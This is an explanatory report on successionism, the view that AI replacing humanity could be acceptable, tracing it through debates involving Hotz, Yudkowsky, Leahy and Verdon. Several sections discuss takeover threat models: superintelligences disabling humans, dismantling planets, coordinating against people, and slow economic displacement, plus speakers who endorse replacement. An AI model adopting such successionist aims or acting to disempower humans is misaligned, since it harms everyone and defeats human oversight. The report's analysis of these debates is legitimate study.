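# When debates about AI risk turn into disagreement over whether humans should be replaced

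## What counts as a successionist value in a debate about AI risk?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. It is a claim about value, whereas most public debate about the dangers of AI concerns how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether anyone can prevent it. Since 2023, several recordings of these debates have shown the argument shift from whether machines will displace humanity to whether that would be bad. In one exchange from 2026, a speaker said he hoped to see humans superseded.

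Successionist ideas are older than the name. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, expected thinking machines to take over from biological humans, and described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, cites him as a forerunner of attitudes now common in the technology industry. *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the name to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, used it for people who foresee that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accept that.

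### Why some people expect AI to end or displace humanity

The case for alarm starts from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Humans dominate the planet largely because no other animal can out-plan them, and a machine that could out-plan humans would take that advantage away. Kulveit (2025) writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that if you imagine minds much more powerful than ours, it is hard to see why we would stay in control, and the future is unlikely to reflect our values by default.

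But a powerful mind might also be a kind one. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee good values. The standard illustration is a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence gives it better ways of making paperclips but no reason to want anything else. It kills everyone, without any hatred, to use the atoms in their bodies. Torres, who retells the example, thinks it is silly, but it shows the logic.

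The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It doesn't settle whether engineers will build one with bad goals, so a debater can accept it and still trust the engineers. Rejecting it has larger consequences. Someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is good has less reason to expect a disaster and less reason to mind if the machines take over.

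Critch thinks human extinction is more likely to happen without a machine rebellion than with one. He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, and industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, education and entertainment. As companies automate, the machine industries become able to sustain one another without human workers or customers. The human industries decline, and people eventually die from pollution, resource depletion, war or some mixture of them. The AI systems could obey their owners throughout. But Critch thinks the process needs a minority of humans, between 1% and 10%, who are willing to let it happen, which makes their values one of the causes of the risk.

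Debaters often state a P(doom), their probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They define the catastrophe differently, and the definition can matter more than the forecast. Critch's figure is 85%. He gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with general, human-level abilities and dies as a result, and a further 50% chance of the slow economic route. He explained to a reader that the 50% covers only worlds in which that loss of control has not happened, so the two numbers can be added. A world that survives the early danger therefore still has about a 77% chance (50 of the remaining 65 points) of ending the slow way.

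A second person with the same expectations, who uses "doom" only for a machine takeover, has a P(doom) of 35%. A third, who uses it only for a universe that has lost all intelligence of earthly origin, might give a figure close to zero, since the machines would carry on after humans were gone. Published figures also rest on different definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about one in ten of an "existential catastrophe" from unaligned AI within a century, which includes outcomes other than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%.

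### Extinction with and without a successor

Torres counts at least six senses of "human extinction" and uses three of them to discuss AI. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction is the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* with no successor. Normative extinction happens when a successor exists but lacks something it ought to have, such as consciousness. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) kept the same meanings for terminal and final extinction.

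An asteroid that killed everyone tomorrow would cause both terminal and final extinction. The paperclip machine would cause terminal but not final extinction, because it would be humanity's successor. It would also cause normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips contains nothing that anyone values. If conscious, flourishing machines took over while the human population gradually died out, the extinction would be terminal only. If the machines kept some of us, the way people keep sheep or dogs, humans would not have gone extinct in any sense, but they would have lost their place as the dominant intelligence. This section uses "displacement" for that loss, whether or not humans die out.

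Because of these differences, two people can agree that we must avoid human extinction and want opposite things. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Torres complains that many of those who warn about extinction count suitable descendants, including machines, as human, so that *Homo sapiens* could vanish without "human extinction" having taken place. Torres applied this to a 22-word statement from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The distinction is sound, but its application here is less secure, because Torres infers what the signatories meant largely from the funding and intellectual history of the group behind the statement. These are weak evidence about any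 one signatory, and Torres concedes that not all of them share that outlook.

How humanity ends matters too. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no people, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", in which people choose to stop having children, and approves only of the second. A debater can also be content with a distant future without humans and still be appalled by a machine that murders them. *Alignment and succession* adds a distinction between control successionism, the view that humans should not steer the future, and experiential successionism, the view that a world where only AIs have experiences could be better than ours. The essay considers the mildest form of control successionism, in which a government uses incorruptible AI systems for some of its work, entirely reasonable. Someone can want an AI to run the country without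 wanting anyone to die.

### Four answers to the question

Suppose one debater asks another whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Replies other than a plain yes fall into four kinds, and the last kind divides into two. The examples are invented.

| Answer | What the speaker claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | It will not happen | "Nobody is going to build a machine that can push eight billion people aside." |
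| Indifference | It may happen, but too late or too far away for me to care | "Maybe in five hundred years, and I've got a mortgage to pay before then." |
| Resignation | It will happen and nobody can stop it | "You can hold this back about as well as you can hold back the tide." |
| Conditional endorsement | It may happen, and that would be fine or good if the successor meets a standard | "If they turn out wiser and happier than us, let them have it." |
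| Unconditional endorsement | It may happen, and that would be fine or good whatever the successor is like | "Whatever wins should inherit, and I don't much mind what it wants." |

If someone is asked whether it would be bad for AI to replace humans, only an answer that endorses replacement is successionist. Listeners understandably hear successionism in other answers too, because they expect "yes, of course it would be bad", and anyone who says something else seems to be avoiding the question. The clearest example is denying that replacement will happen. The questioner asked whether replacement would be bad, but the speaker only addressed whether it was likely, so the listener assumes an opinion the speaker hasn't given.

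Indifference is easier to confuse with successionism, because Critch deliberately counts some indifferent people as successionists. Alongside those who think humanity deserves to go or who regard AIs as our children, he includes people who expect to die anyway and care more about their own goals, and people fixed on some short-term aim. He does this because he is forecasting what people will permit, and indifferent people permit as much as enthusiastic ones. This broad definition also affects how common successionism looks. Critch guesses, from his own conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. That is not an estimate of how many think replacement would be good. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2026) describes a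 narrower group, all of whom endorse replacement. They think that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values, and that we should hand over the world even if we go extinct.

People confuse resignation with endorsement partly because the two often occur together. Kulveit expects successionist ideologies to present replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable", and a speaker who starts by calling it inevitable can come to call it desirable without noticing. But the two attitudes are different. In the comments on Kulveit's post, one reader compared how people cope with AI to how they cope with mortality, and distinguished accepting death as inevitable from recasting it as good. Another reader replied that accepting death brought little comfort; it was simply going to happen. Most people see their own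 deaths that way without being considered pro-death.

The answers should be kept apart because they have different cruxes, the points on which a speaker's conclusion depends. Good evidence that superintelligence is feasible should trouble a denier. An indifferent speaker might change position on learning that it is ten years away rather than five hundred, and a resigned speaker might do so on seeing a treaty that could work. Someone who endorses replacement could accept all of this without changing position, because the disagreement would be about what humans are worth or what the machines would be.

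People mistake conditional endorsement of succession for approval of whatever AI companies are building. Kulveit thinks some successionists encourage this by defending the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then behaving as though they had shown that the forms we are likely to get are good. But some people defend the modest claim sincerely. A reader of *Alignment and succession* imagined people of the future finding a particular AI so compassionate and intelligent that they would choose it as their descendant over having biological children. Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 on the idea of a "worthy successor", also sets a standard, which combines capability and moral value. So it matters what the speaker's standard is and whether they think AI is on course to meet it. If the standard is intelligence, and the speaker also rejects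 the orthogonality thesis, the condition rules out no superintelligence.

### What counts as evidence

The same standard applies to every debate: the speaker's own words, when they occur in the recording, the question that prompted them, and any later correction. All four matter in the investor Peter Thiel's 2025 interview with the *New York Times*. The columnist Ross Douthat asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know, then that the question implied many others. As Thiel hesitated, Douthat remarked on how long he was taking. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes.

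Quotations that stop at Thiel's hesitation make him sound indifferent to humanity's survival, but in the full exchange he goes on to answer yes. Douthat had just been talking about successor species and the merger of minds with machines, so Thiel may have paused over what "the human race" was supposed to include. He then said that he wanted people to transform their bodies and minds radically, and later that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Torres classes this wish for transformation as "pro-extinctionism" because it aims at a successor to the present species, but acknowledges that Thiel does not seem to favour replacement by separate AIs. By the standard used here, Thiel's pause does not count as an answer, and he did not endorse replacement by AI.

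Torres puts Yudkowsky in the same class for saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. The remark is a real endorsement of replacing humanity, but only under conditions that Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, plainly does not think anyone is about to meet.

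Sometimes a quotation is another person's description of the speaker's view. Writers on AI risk often quote Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as saying that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The phrase comes from *Life 3.0*, where the physicist Max Tegmark describes Page's position. Tegmark's description may well be accurate, but readers cannot check a recording to see whether Page said "natural", "desirable", or both. The wording matters because a person can call the step natural out of resignation, without endorsing it as desirable.

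The recorded debates raise a milder form of this problem. Some have full transcripts, so readers can check a speaker's exact words and the question that came before them. For others, this report relies on listeners' notes. Notes are good evidence that a subject came up and of roughly which side a speaker was on, but a note-taker who wrote "fine with AI replacing us" may have heard any of the four answers. The report states whether it relies on a transcript or notes for each debate.

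## Did George Hotz accept human displacement in his 2023 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky?

George Hotz expected machines to outgrow humans, but he wasn't much troubled by what they might do to people afterwards. In his August 2023 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued mainly that the process would be slow and that the machines would be too busy fighting one another. His position was mostly indifference, with some denial. He did not argue that it would be good for machines to replace humanity.

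Hotz, an American programmer born in 1989, became known for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, according to the encyclopedia entry *George Hotz*. By 2023 he had founded comma.ai, which works on self-driving cars, and tiny corp, which builds software and computers for AI. He and Yudkowsky debated for about 90 minutes, live on YouTube and Twitter, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. Patel had previously interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours, trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill us all (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He opened the debate by promising to mostly stay out of the way, according to a transcript in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). He asked few questions, but two of them drew Hotz's most revealing answers.

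The times and paraphrases below come from one viewer's published notes on the whole debate, unless the sentence names another source. The note-taker sided with Yudkowsky on most points, so the notes may make Hotz sound more careless than he was.

### Speed and the size of the gap

Four minutes into the debate, Hotz accepted the orthogonality thesis, so he couldn't count on a superintelligence working out that it ought to be kind. He also accepted that an AI could improve its own design. But he rejected the idea that an intelligence could suddenly take off inside a server farm and kill everyone with diamond nanobots, the hypothetical molecular machines from Yudkowsky's best-known example. He called that an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

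Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on a sudden jump. If the gap between human and machine abilities grew large enough, humans would lose, however long the gap took to open. Hotz kept returning to speed, and several times announced that they now agreed there would be no sudden jump. Yudkowsky denied having agreed and said the point wouldn't change his mind. Hotz argued that speed matters because it lets people know when to shut a system down, and because slow progress leaves time to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that suit humans. Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on alignment and they weren't going to solve it.

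Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that debates like this one fail to isolate the disagreement. The complaint is fair, but the two men were closer than they sounded on one important matter, the danger of a large enough gap in intelligence. According to a viewer who transcribed the exchange, Hotz asked about 15 minutes in, "If aliens were to show up here, we're dead, right?" Yudkowsky gave unknown aliens perhaps a five percent chance of being nice. Hotz agreed that humans would be "in trouble" against intelligences billions of times smarter than they are. He didn't describe this danger as something to welcome, and he doubted that the gap would open soon.

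Hotz was confident that no superintelligence would arrive within ten years, but he said it wouldn't surprise him if AIs surpassed humans at every task within 50. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI safety debate*, a viewer's summary, gives his range as 15 to 50 years. Another viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agreed with Hotz that timelines matter but objected that he seemed to infer that superintelligence was decades away from the fact that nobody knows when it will arrive.

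The two also argued about nanotechnology. Hotz said that designing nanobots was a hard search problem, and when Yudkowsky kept asking why, the discussion went in circles. Hotz (2023) gave a fuller argument the next day in a blog post, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wrote that everyone accepts that a superintelligence won't be able to crack AES, a standard form of encryption, because the search is too large, so we should expect many other searches to be too hard for it. The comparison is weak because cryptographers designed AES to have no shortcuts, and nobody designed chemistry to be hard to exploit. Yudkowsky had pointed out during the debate that bacteria already copy themselves. He also told Hotz to ignore the nanobots if they seemed implausible, since his own conclusion didn't depend on them.

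### Could superintelligences cooperate?

Hotz came to think that the debate depended on whether the machines could cooperate with one another. Yudkowsky had compared humans to planets. He said some AIs might be like moons that help us, but others would be like suns that act together, and no number of moons and planets outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the machines would act together at all. Since humans fight wars against other humans, he asked why a war would be between humans and machines.

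Their test case was the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. You score more by defecting whether your opponent cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). So two players who reason this way get 1 point each, though both would have preferred 3. If they play only once, neither can punish the other later for defecting.

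Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would find a way to reach mutual cooperation. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had already shown how some simple programs could do it. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate with me; otherwise defect". If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs can prove this conditional about themselves. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" can also prove *P*. So a proof that both cooperate does exist, the programs find it, and both cooperate. Nobody can exploit such a program, because it never cooperates without proof that the other will too.

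Hotz accepted the result for these "modal agents" but denied that it applied to real machines. Programs in general can't prove such things about one another, and he expected AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can read. He was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not produce such proofs. The result also requires each side to show the other its source code, which he said was the last thing he'd do in a negotiation.

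In the comments under *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI safety debate*, one commenter replied that the machines needn't reveal themselves. Each could write a separate, readable program to negotiate for it, and the two programs could meet in an arena that revealed only the outcome. Another asked why anyone would respect the outcome, since a machine could send an honest-looking negotiator, collect the concessions and then break the deal, with no neutral party to punish it. The reply was that a superintelligence could also predict which agreements others would keep, and that all sides would gain by avoiding the waste of a war. Someone else proposed hardware that lets each party check what the other is running, much as a phone proves its identity. Nobody in the thread showed that this would work between rebel machines running on whatever equipment they could find, and Hotz's doubts on this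 point are reasonable.

Doubts about cooperation in the one-shot game were not enough to support Hotz's hope that machines unable to cooperate would never unite against humans, and that people could live among them or even play them off against one another. The machines he described would deal with each other for centuries, and repeated dealings make cooperation much easier because a traitor can expect retaliation. He also accepted that factions of machines could form alliances and split a loser's resources, and humans might be an early loser. The commenter who defended him most energetically described a scenario in which ten superintelligences agree to defeat the humans and divide their property, and then nine of them turn on the tenth. In that scenario the alliance falls apart, as Hotz predicted, but only after humans have lost.

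The machines might not need an alliance to wipe out humanity, just as two armies can destroy a forest by fighting in it. In his closing statement, which a viewer transcribed in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI safety debate*, Yudkowsky granted for the sake of argument that the machines would have "desires pointing in multiple directions", but he still concluded that humans would die because none of those desires would be for people to live. He compared schemes for playing superintelligences against one another to perpetual motion machines, which grow more complicated until the inventor can no longer see the flaw. So Hotz could have won the dispute over cooperation without settling whether humans survive.

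### Leaving it to future generations

At about 46 minutes, Yudkowsky said that one of a superintelligence's first moves would be to disable humans, because they could build a rival. Hotz answered that his real worry was that AIs would give us everything we ever wanted. He then allowed that machines might come back for humans once they had taken the other planets and built a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. He saw no reason to worry until then, because he wasn't the easy target. Earlier he had said that a machine in need of atoms would go for something easier, such as Jupiter, and that he would fight back with AIs and other humans on his side.

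Hotz's answer combined denial with indifference. He denied that the machines would attack soon, but he granted that they might attack eventually and didn't seem to mind. At 1:18:45, Patel asked why, if the machines built their Dyson spheres first, they wouldn't kill humans afterwards. Hotz replied that this wasn't his problem, that it would all happen slowly, and that future generations could deal with it. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that. Hotz's reply was indifferent because he didn't deny that the killing might happen, call it unstoppable, or defend it.

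The objection matters for judging Hotz's attitude, because someone who doesn't care about a distant event may care a great deal about a nearer one. Hotz estimated that machines would come for human atoms in about 1,000 years. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI safety debate* gives figures for checking this estimate. Humanity now uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of material. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, the moons of Jupiter and the asteroid belt together total about 1.44 × 10²⁴ kg, roughly 1.3 billion times as much. Because 2³⁰ is a little over a billion, the machines would need only about 30 doublings to use it all.

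| Time to double | Where the figure comes from | Years until the material runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | Growth of today's world economy | About 700 |
| 5 years | The viewer's assumption about robots | About 150 |
| 2 years | A growth rate Hotz welcomed the next day | About 60 |

(The viewer gives 649 years for a doubling time of five years, but the figures only support something that long if growth stays close to today's rate.)

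Only the slowest growth rate puts the danger nearly a millennium away, and Hotz expected faster growth. In his blog post, he estimated the computing power of all machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ operations per second) and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. Machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up, which would take 64 years if they doubled every four years, as he thought they would. He expected machines to take over the world's work gradually, until the economy was doubling every two years, and he wrote that this "doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!" Another 60 years at that rate would use up the nearby planets and moons. On his own assumptions, the danger is therefore around 125 years away, when the grandchildren of children born in 2023 would be in their sixties.

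A commenter pointed out that the need to get rid of waste heat would slow down machines that take planets apart, but thought this would make things worse for humans. If work on Mars hit a limit, the machines would have good reason to start on Earth soon afterwards. They might even cool the Earth first with a sunshade in space, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Earth is a harder target than Jupiter, but that protects humans only while the machines can't dismantle both at once.

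### The closing minutes

At 1:24:00 Hotz said they had found the crux. He argued that superintelligences could never be sure of one another's cooperation, so everything would keep betraying everything else forever, and he called this great. Patel asked why this would save humans even if it were true. The discussion moved on to the familiar suggestions that nature still exists although humans dominate it, and that superintelligences might like us and keep us around. Hotz closed by describing machines fighting one another over resources while humans fought other humans.

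The note-taker wrote that Hotz asserted "this will go fine for him" and that he was fine with the outcome, and admitted to not understanding this at all. This is the closest Hotz came to endorsement in the debate. He made a judgement about value when he called a future with superintelligences that nobody controls "great". If he meant the word to include a world that machines had taken from humans, he would be a successionist, and an unconditional one, since he set no standard for the machines to meet.

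The evidence favours a weaker reading, that Hotz was pleased about a balance of power in which he expected to survive. In the note-taker's account, Hotz never says he valued the machines, or anything they would create, for their own sake. The note-taker was a critic who found his position baffling and thought it plainly led to a future without humans, so they had good reason to record such a remark. Hotz also used the word "great" about the machines' failure to cooperate, which he thought kept people safe. In his blog post, he calls it "a good thing" that AIs will remain unreadable, just before he argues that unreadable AIs can't make binding deals. People who think the balance would fail hear him approving of their deaths, but he was forecasting that it would hold.

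According to one viewer, Hotz said about 12 minutes into the debate that he hoped our civilization would spread across the galaxy. He may have meant humans, or humans and their machines together. Either hope is hard to reconcile with having no interest in what happens after his own lifetime. Perhaps, like many people, he cared about the distant future when he imagined it going well and set it aside when Yudkowsky described it going badly.

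Yudkowsky was more explicit about what he wanted. In the closing statement transcribed in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI safety debate*, he said it wouldn't be enough for a machine to be willing to keep humanity around. He also wanted people to be alive and free, in a galaxy turned into something interesting. In the future he expected, there might be Dyson spheres but "not people to wonder at them and care about each other". He objected to that emptiness as well as to the deaths. This fits his willingness, as a last resort, to give up humanity for the right kind of superintelligence, because the successors he rejected here wouldn't wonder or care.

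Patel asked Hotz why the machines wouldn't kill people later and why conflicts among the machines would save anyone. Both questions were about what would happen. A listener could easily conclude from Hotz's replies that he didn't mind if humanity ended, but nobody seems to have asked him whether a galaxy with Dyson spheres and no people would be a loss.

### What Hotz told Lex Fridman

Hotz spoke at much greater length that year on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and the full *Transcript for George Hotz* makes his wording easier to check. Fridman asked whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone. Hotz said, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." Three minutes later he took most of this back, saying that AI would kill "everything we call society today" but that he did not think it would kill the human species, which he called incredibly hard to do.

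Hotz described a disaster that humans bring on themselves. They would use AI to manipulate one another, or watch an endless stream of perfectly tailored video until they forgot to eat or stopped having children. His remark to Yudkowsky about AIs that give us everything we want reflected the same fear. He imagined the survivors rebuilding a society something like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology. He thought the AIs would probably die out, so humans would outlast them rather than be replaced. Living cells can reproduce, but robots need microchips, which come from factories that depend on most of the world's industry. Hotz expected engineers to build superintelligence long before they built machines that could survive alone.

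He also told Fridman that a machine rebelling against its creator was "sci-fi B movie garbage". That is hard to reconcile with the debate, where he described machines seizing planets and fighting wars for their own ends. The two accounts may cover different periods, with people misusing AI at first and independent machines coming much later. But he never set out that sequence, and if the early machines die out, nobody is left to build the Dyson sphere. In both accounts, he seems to think he has little to fear from the machines themselves.

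Other passages sound more like successionism. Hotz called AI "just another stack for life", meaning that silicon might support living things as biology does. He couldn't wait to have AI friends more intelligent than himself. Near the end he said he wouldn't discriminate between biological and silicon life, and that he wanted his creations to stand eye to eye with him. Someone who valued both kinds of life equally might not care which inherited the future, but treating machines as equals doesn't commit anyone to giving way to them. Hotz made the remark about discrimination while talking about his love of computers and the chance that they might one day return it, and standing "eye to eye" requires both parties to exist. He was also sceptical about the machine minds of the time, and thought that language models were less conscious than a chicken.

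Hotz spoke warmly of effective accelerationism, an online movement begun in 2022 that favours the fastest possible technological growth. His stated reason was that growth lifts people out of poverty and makes food cheap. He said that people who treat energy use as a moral wrong are "diminishing humanity". These views would make little sense if he thought humanity had served its purpose. When Fridman asked what the human species should do with an open-source superintelligence, Hotz replied, "That's not up to me. I'm not a central planner." He said everyone would have their own ideas and the best ones should win. In the August debate he again declined to choose a future for humanity as a whole, telling Patel that the matter belonged to future generations.

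### Sovereignty and the debate with Connor Leahy

Politics explains much of Hotz's position. He also debated Connor Leahy, who co-founded the open-source AI group EleutherAI and then the AI company Conjecture. Tim Scarfe moderated the 90-minute event, and an automatically generated transcript covers most of it, with many errors. Hotz opened by agreeing with Leahy's slogan that humanity is "super, super fucked". He argued that computers improve quickly while people hardly change, so computers will overtake people, and only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war could prevent it. He was resigned to the arrival of superintelligence but thought people could still decide who would have it.

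Hotz used the analogy of a chicken farm, where one man rules thousands of chickens because he is more intelligent, and said he didn't want to be a chicken. He was afraid of a small group having a superintelligence when he did not, but not of living among superintelligences. His solution was to give powerful AI to everyone, so that no company or government could dominate. Leahy replied that nobody would get that far. Unless someone solved some very hard technical problems, he argued, superintelligences would ignore people instead of working for them, just as a farmer has no use for chickens once he finds a better source of food.

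Hotz and Leahy went on to argue about freedom and how people ought to live. Hotz's ideal was individual sovereignty, with each household producing its own food, water, electricity and health care. If he had a superintelligence in his closet, he would have it build a spaceship, leave Earth at close to the speed of light and block all communication behind him. Leahy didn't think anyone had to prove which way of life was best. He wanted people to trade, so that each of them could spend his share on the things he found beautiful, and he wanted his friends to be alive in 50 years. Leahy said he thought they would both like such a world but disagreed about how to get there.

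Hotz and Leahy disagreed most sharply about what it would take to prevent a disaster. Leahy thought that people could coordinate well enough to stop anyone from building something that might destroy everything. Hotz thought that this would take an unbelievable degree of tyranny, and said, "I'd rather die." The remark expresses the old idea that liberty matters more than life, not a preference for human extinction, though it could be mistaken for one. But a policy that risks everyone's death also risks the deaths of those who would choose to live under the tyranny. Hotz had similarly told Fridman that he would always take anarchy over tyranny because anarchy at least gives you a chance.

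Hotz also told Leahy that people team up mainly when they see an opportunity to scam somebody else, citing the founding of America as an example. This undercuts his later argument against Yudkowsky, because if superintelligences worked the same way, their natural target would be the richest and weakest party nearby, which at the start would be humanity.

In the last minutes of their debate, Leahy told Hotz that the problem would be solved if Hotz could show him how to make an AI that loved him. Hotz said he would be nice to it, treat it as an equal and hope for the best, since that was all anyone could do. He said an AI kept in a box would hate its keepers and kill them, while one left free could also kill him if it really wanted to, "but like, why?" Hotz was assuming that a machine needs a motive such as resentment to kill anyone. He had given up that assumption when he accepted the orthogonality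 thesis in the debate with Yudkowsky, because a machine with almost any goal might find a use for the atoms in his body.

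## What did Guillaume Verdon say about human survival when Connor Leahy pressed him in 2024?

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), had written that his movement had no particular loyalty to biological life. Connor Leahy spent much of their nearly three-hour debate, released in February 2024, trying to find out whether Verdon valued anything besides growth, and Verdon admitted at least once that he did. One of Leahy's supporters complained afterwards that Verdon wouldn't examine what his philosophy implied for humans, which suggests that he neither welcomed nor condemned a future without them. Verdon spoke more directly about such a future in an interview two years later.

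Verdon is a Canadian who led quantum machine learning research at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, and then founded Extropic, which designs energy-efficient computers for AI. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes e/acc as Verdon's counterforce to people who sow distrust of technology. Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He kept his real name secret until *Forbes* identified him in late 2023 by matching recordings of his voice.

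Leahy, the head of Conjecture, who also debated Hotz, debated Verdon on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The times below follow the chapter list in MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). MLST's notes to the video say that the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public arguments, mapped this debate. This account of what the two men said relies mostly on viewers' notes, with a few passages that a commenter copied from a machine transcript. The viewers disagreed sharply about who had argued well, so their biases don't all favor the same side.

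### Growth, free energy and biological life

Verdon wrote e/acc's main statement of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord. The paper starts with free energy, the energy available to do work. Petrol has plenty of it. When an engine burns petrol, the total energy stays the same, but much of it ends up in lukewarm gas that can't drive anything. Living things stay alive by capturing free energy and giving off waste heat, which increases entropy (roughly, disorder). The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

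The word "exponentially" comes from a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, then

probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reversal = e^σ

A process that produces 10 units is therefore about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards. But the theorem compares a process with its reversal. To compare two different futures, you would also need to know how hard each one is to reach. A stack of firewood would release a lot of free energy if it burned, but it can sit in a shed for years if nothing lights it. So the theorem doesn't show that the future with the biggest civilisation is the most likely.

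Verdon and Bayeslord apply the principle to far more than chemistry. They argue that evolution favours whatever replicates best, that intelligence helps living things find resources, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the companies that use them well. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places this extension to markets and countries at the core of e/acc. The two founders urge people to follow the "will of the universe", have faith in the process and speed it up. They oppose heavy regulation because it makes everyone do the same thing, and they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.

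They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. The two argue that consciousness will have to be "transduced" to non-biological materials to reach the stars, and they compare loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have evolved if every earlier species had feared the new branches of its family tree.

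None of this requires anyone to die. "Transduced" could mean that people copy their own minds into computers. One reader who liked that idea pointed out that Verdon would call the result posthuman, though others might see it as a continuation of human life. But the argument would hold even if no human did this. If the aim is to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe, machines that were never human count just as much, and the authors call staying anchored to the human form "counter-productive".

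They do say there is no need to worry about creating "zombie" successors, meaning capable machines with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They cite no evidence for this, and nobody has much. One reader of the passage thought it plausible, since evolution presumably gave us consciousness because it was the shortest route to our abilities. But the same reader doubted that fun or happiness gives much advantage, so the machines that win out could be conscious but joyless.

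Verdon and Bayeslord seem to endorse humanity's successors only if they meet a certain standard. But they also believe that competition will enforce this standard automatically, so they give no one a reason to check whether a particular AI meets it.

### Does e/acc welcome extinction?

Critics had accused Verdon and his movement, e/acc, of accepting human extinction before he met Leahy. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argued that if we take the idea of human-level AI seriously, e/acc aims at "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". In December 2023 a critical blogger wrote that Verdon supported actions he himself expected would probably kill everyone, and was fine with that. Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon had little to debate, since they agreed about what would happen and disagreed about whether it was terrible or good. The blogger estimated from surveys that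 only about 15% of the people who put "e/acc" in their profiles shared Verdon's view.

A defender replied in the comments that Verdon had said he didn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. On this account, e/acc is a theory of "alignment by default". Markets reward whatever creates value, and killing workers and customers destroys value, so AIs that develop in markets won't do it. The defender also thought that if an asteroid killed every human, or people stopped having enough children, an e/acc supporter would be glad that conscious machines remained.

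If the defender is right, Verdon was denying the charge. He didn't think the massacre was coming, and approving of machines that outlive us after an asteroid is very different from approving of machines that kill us. The faith in markets is harder to accept. Critch forecasts that people will lose out as machine industries learn to trade with one another, which would involve no massacre and no market failure in the usual sense, and every company would keep making money.

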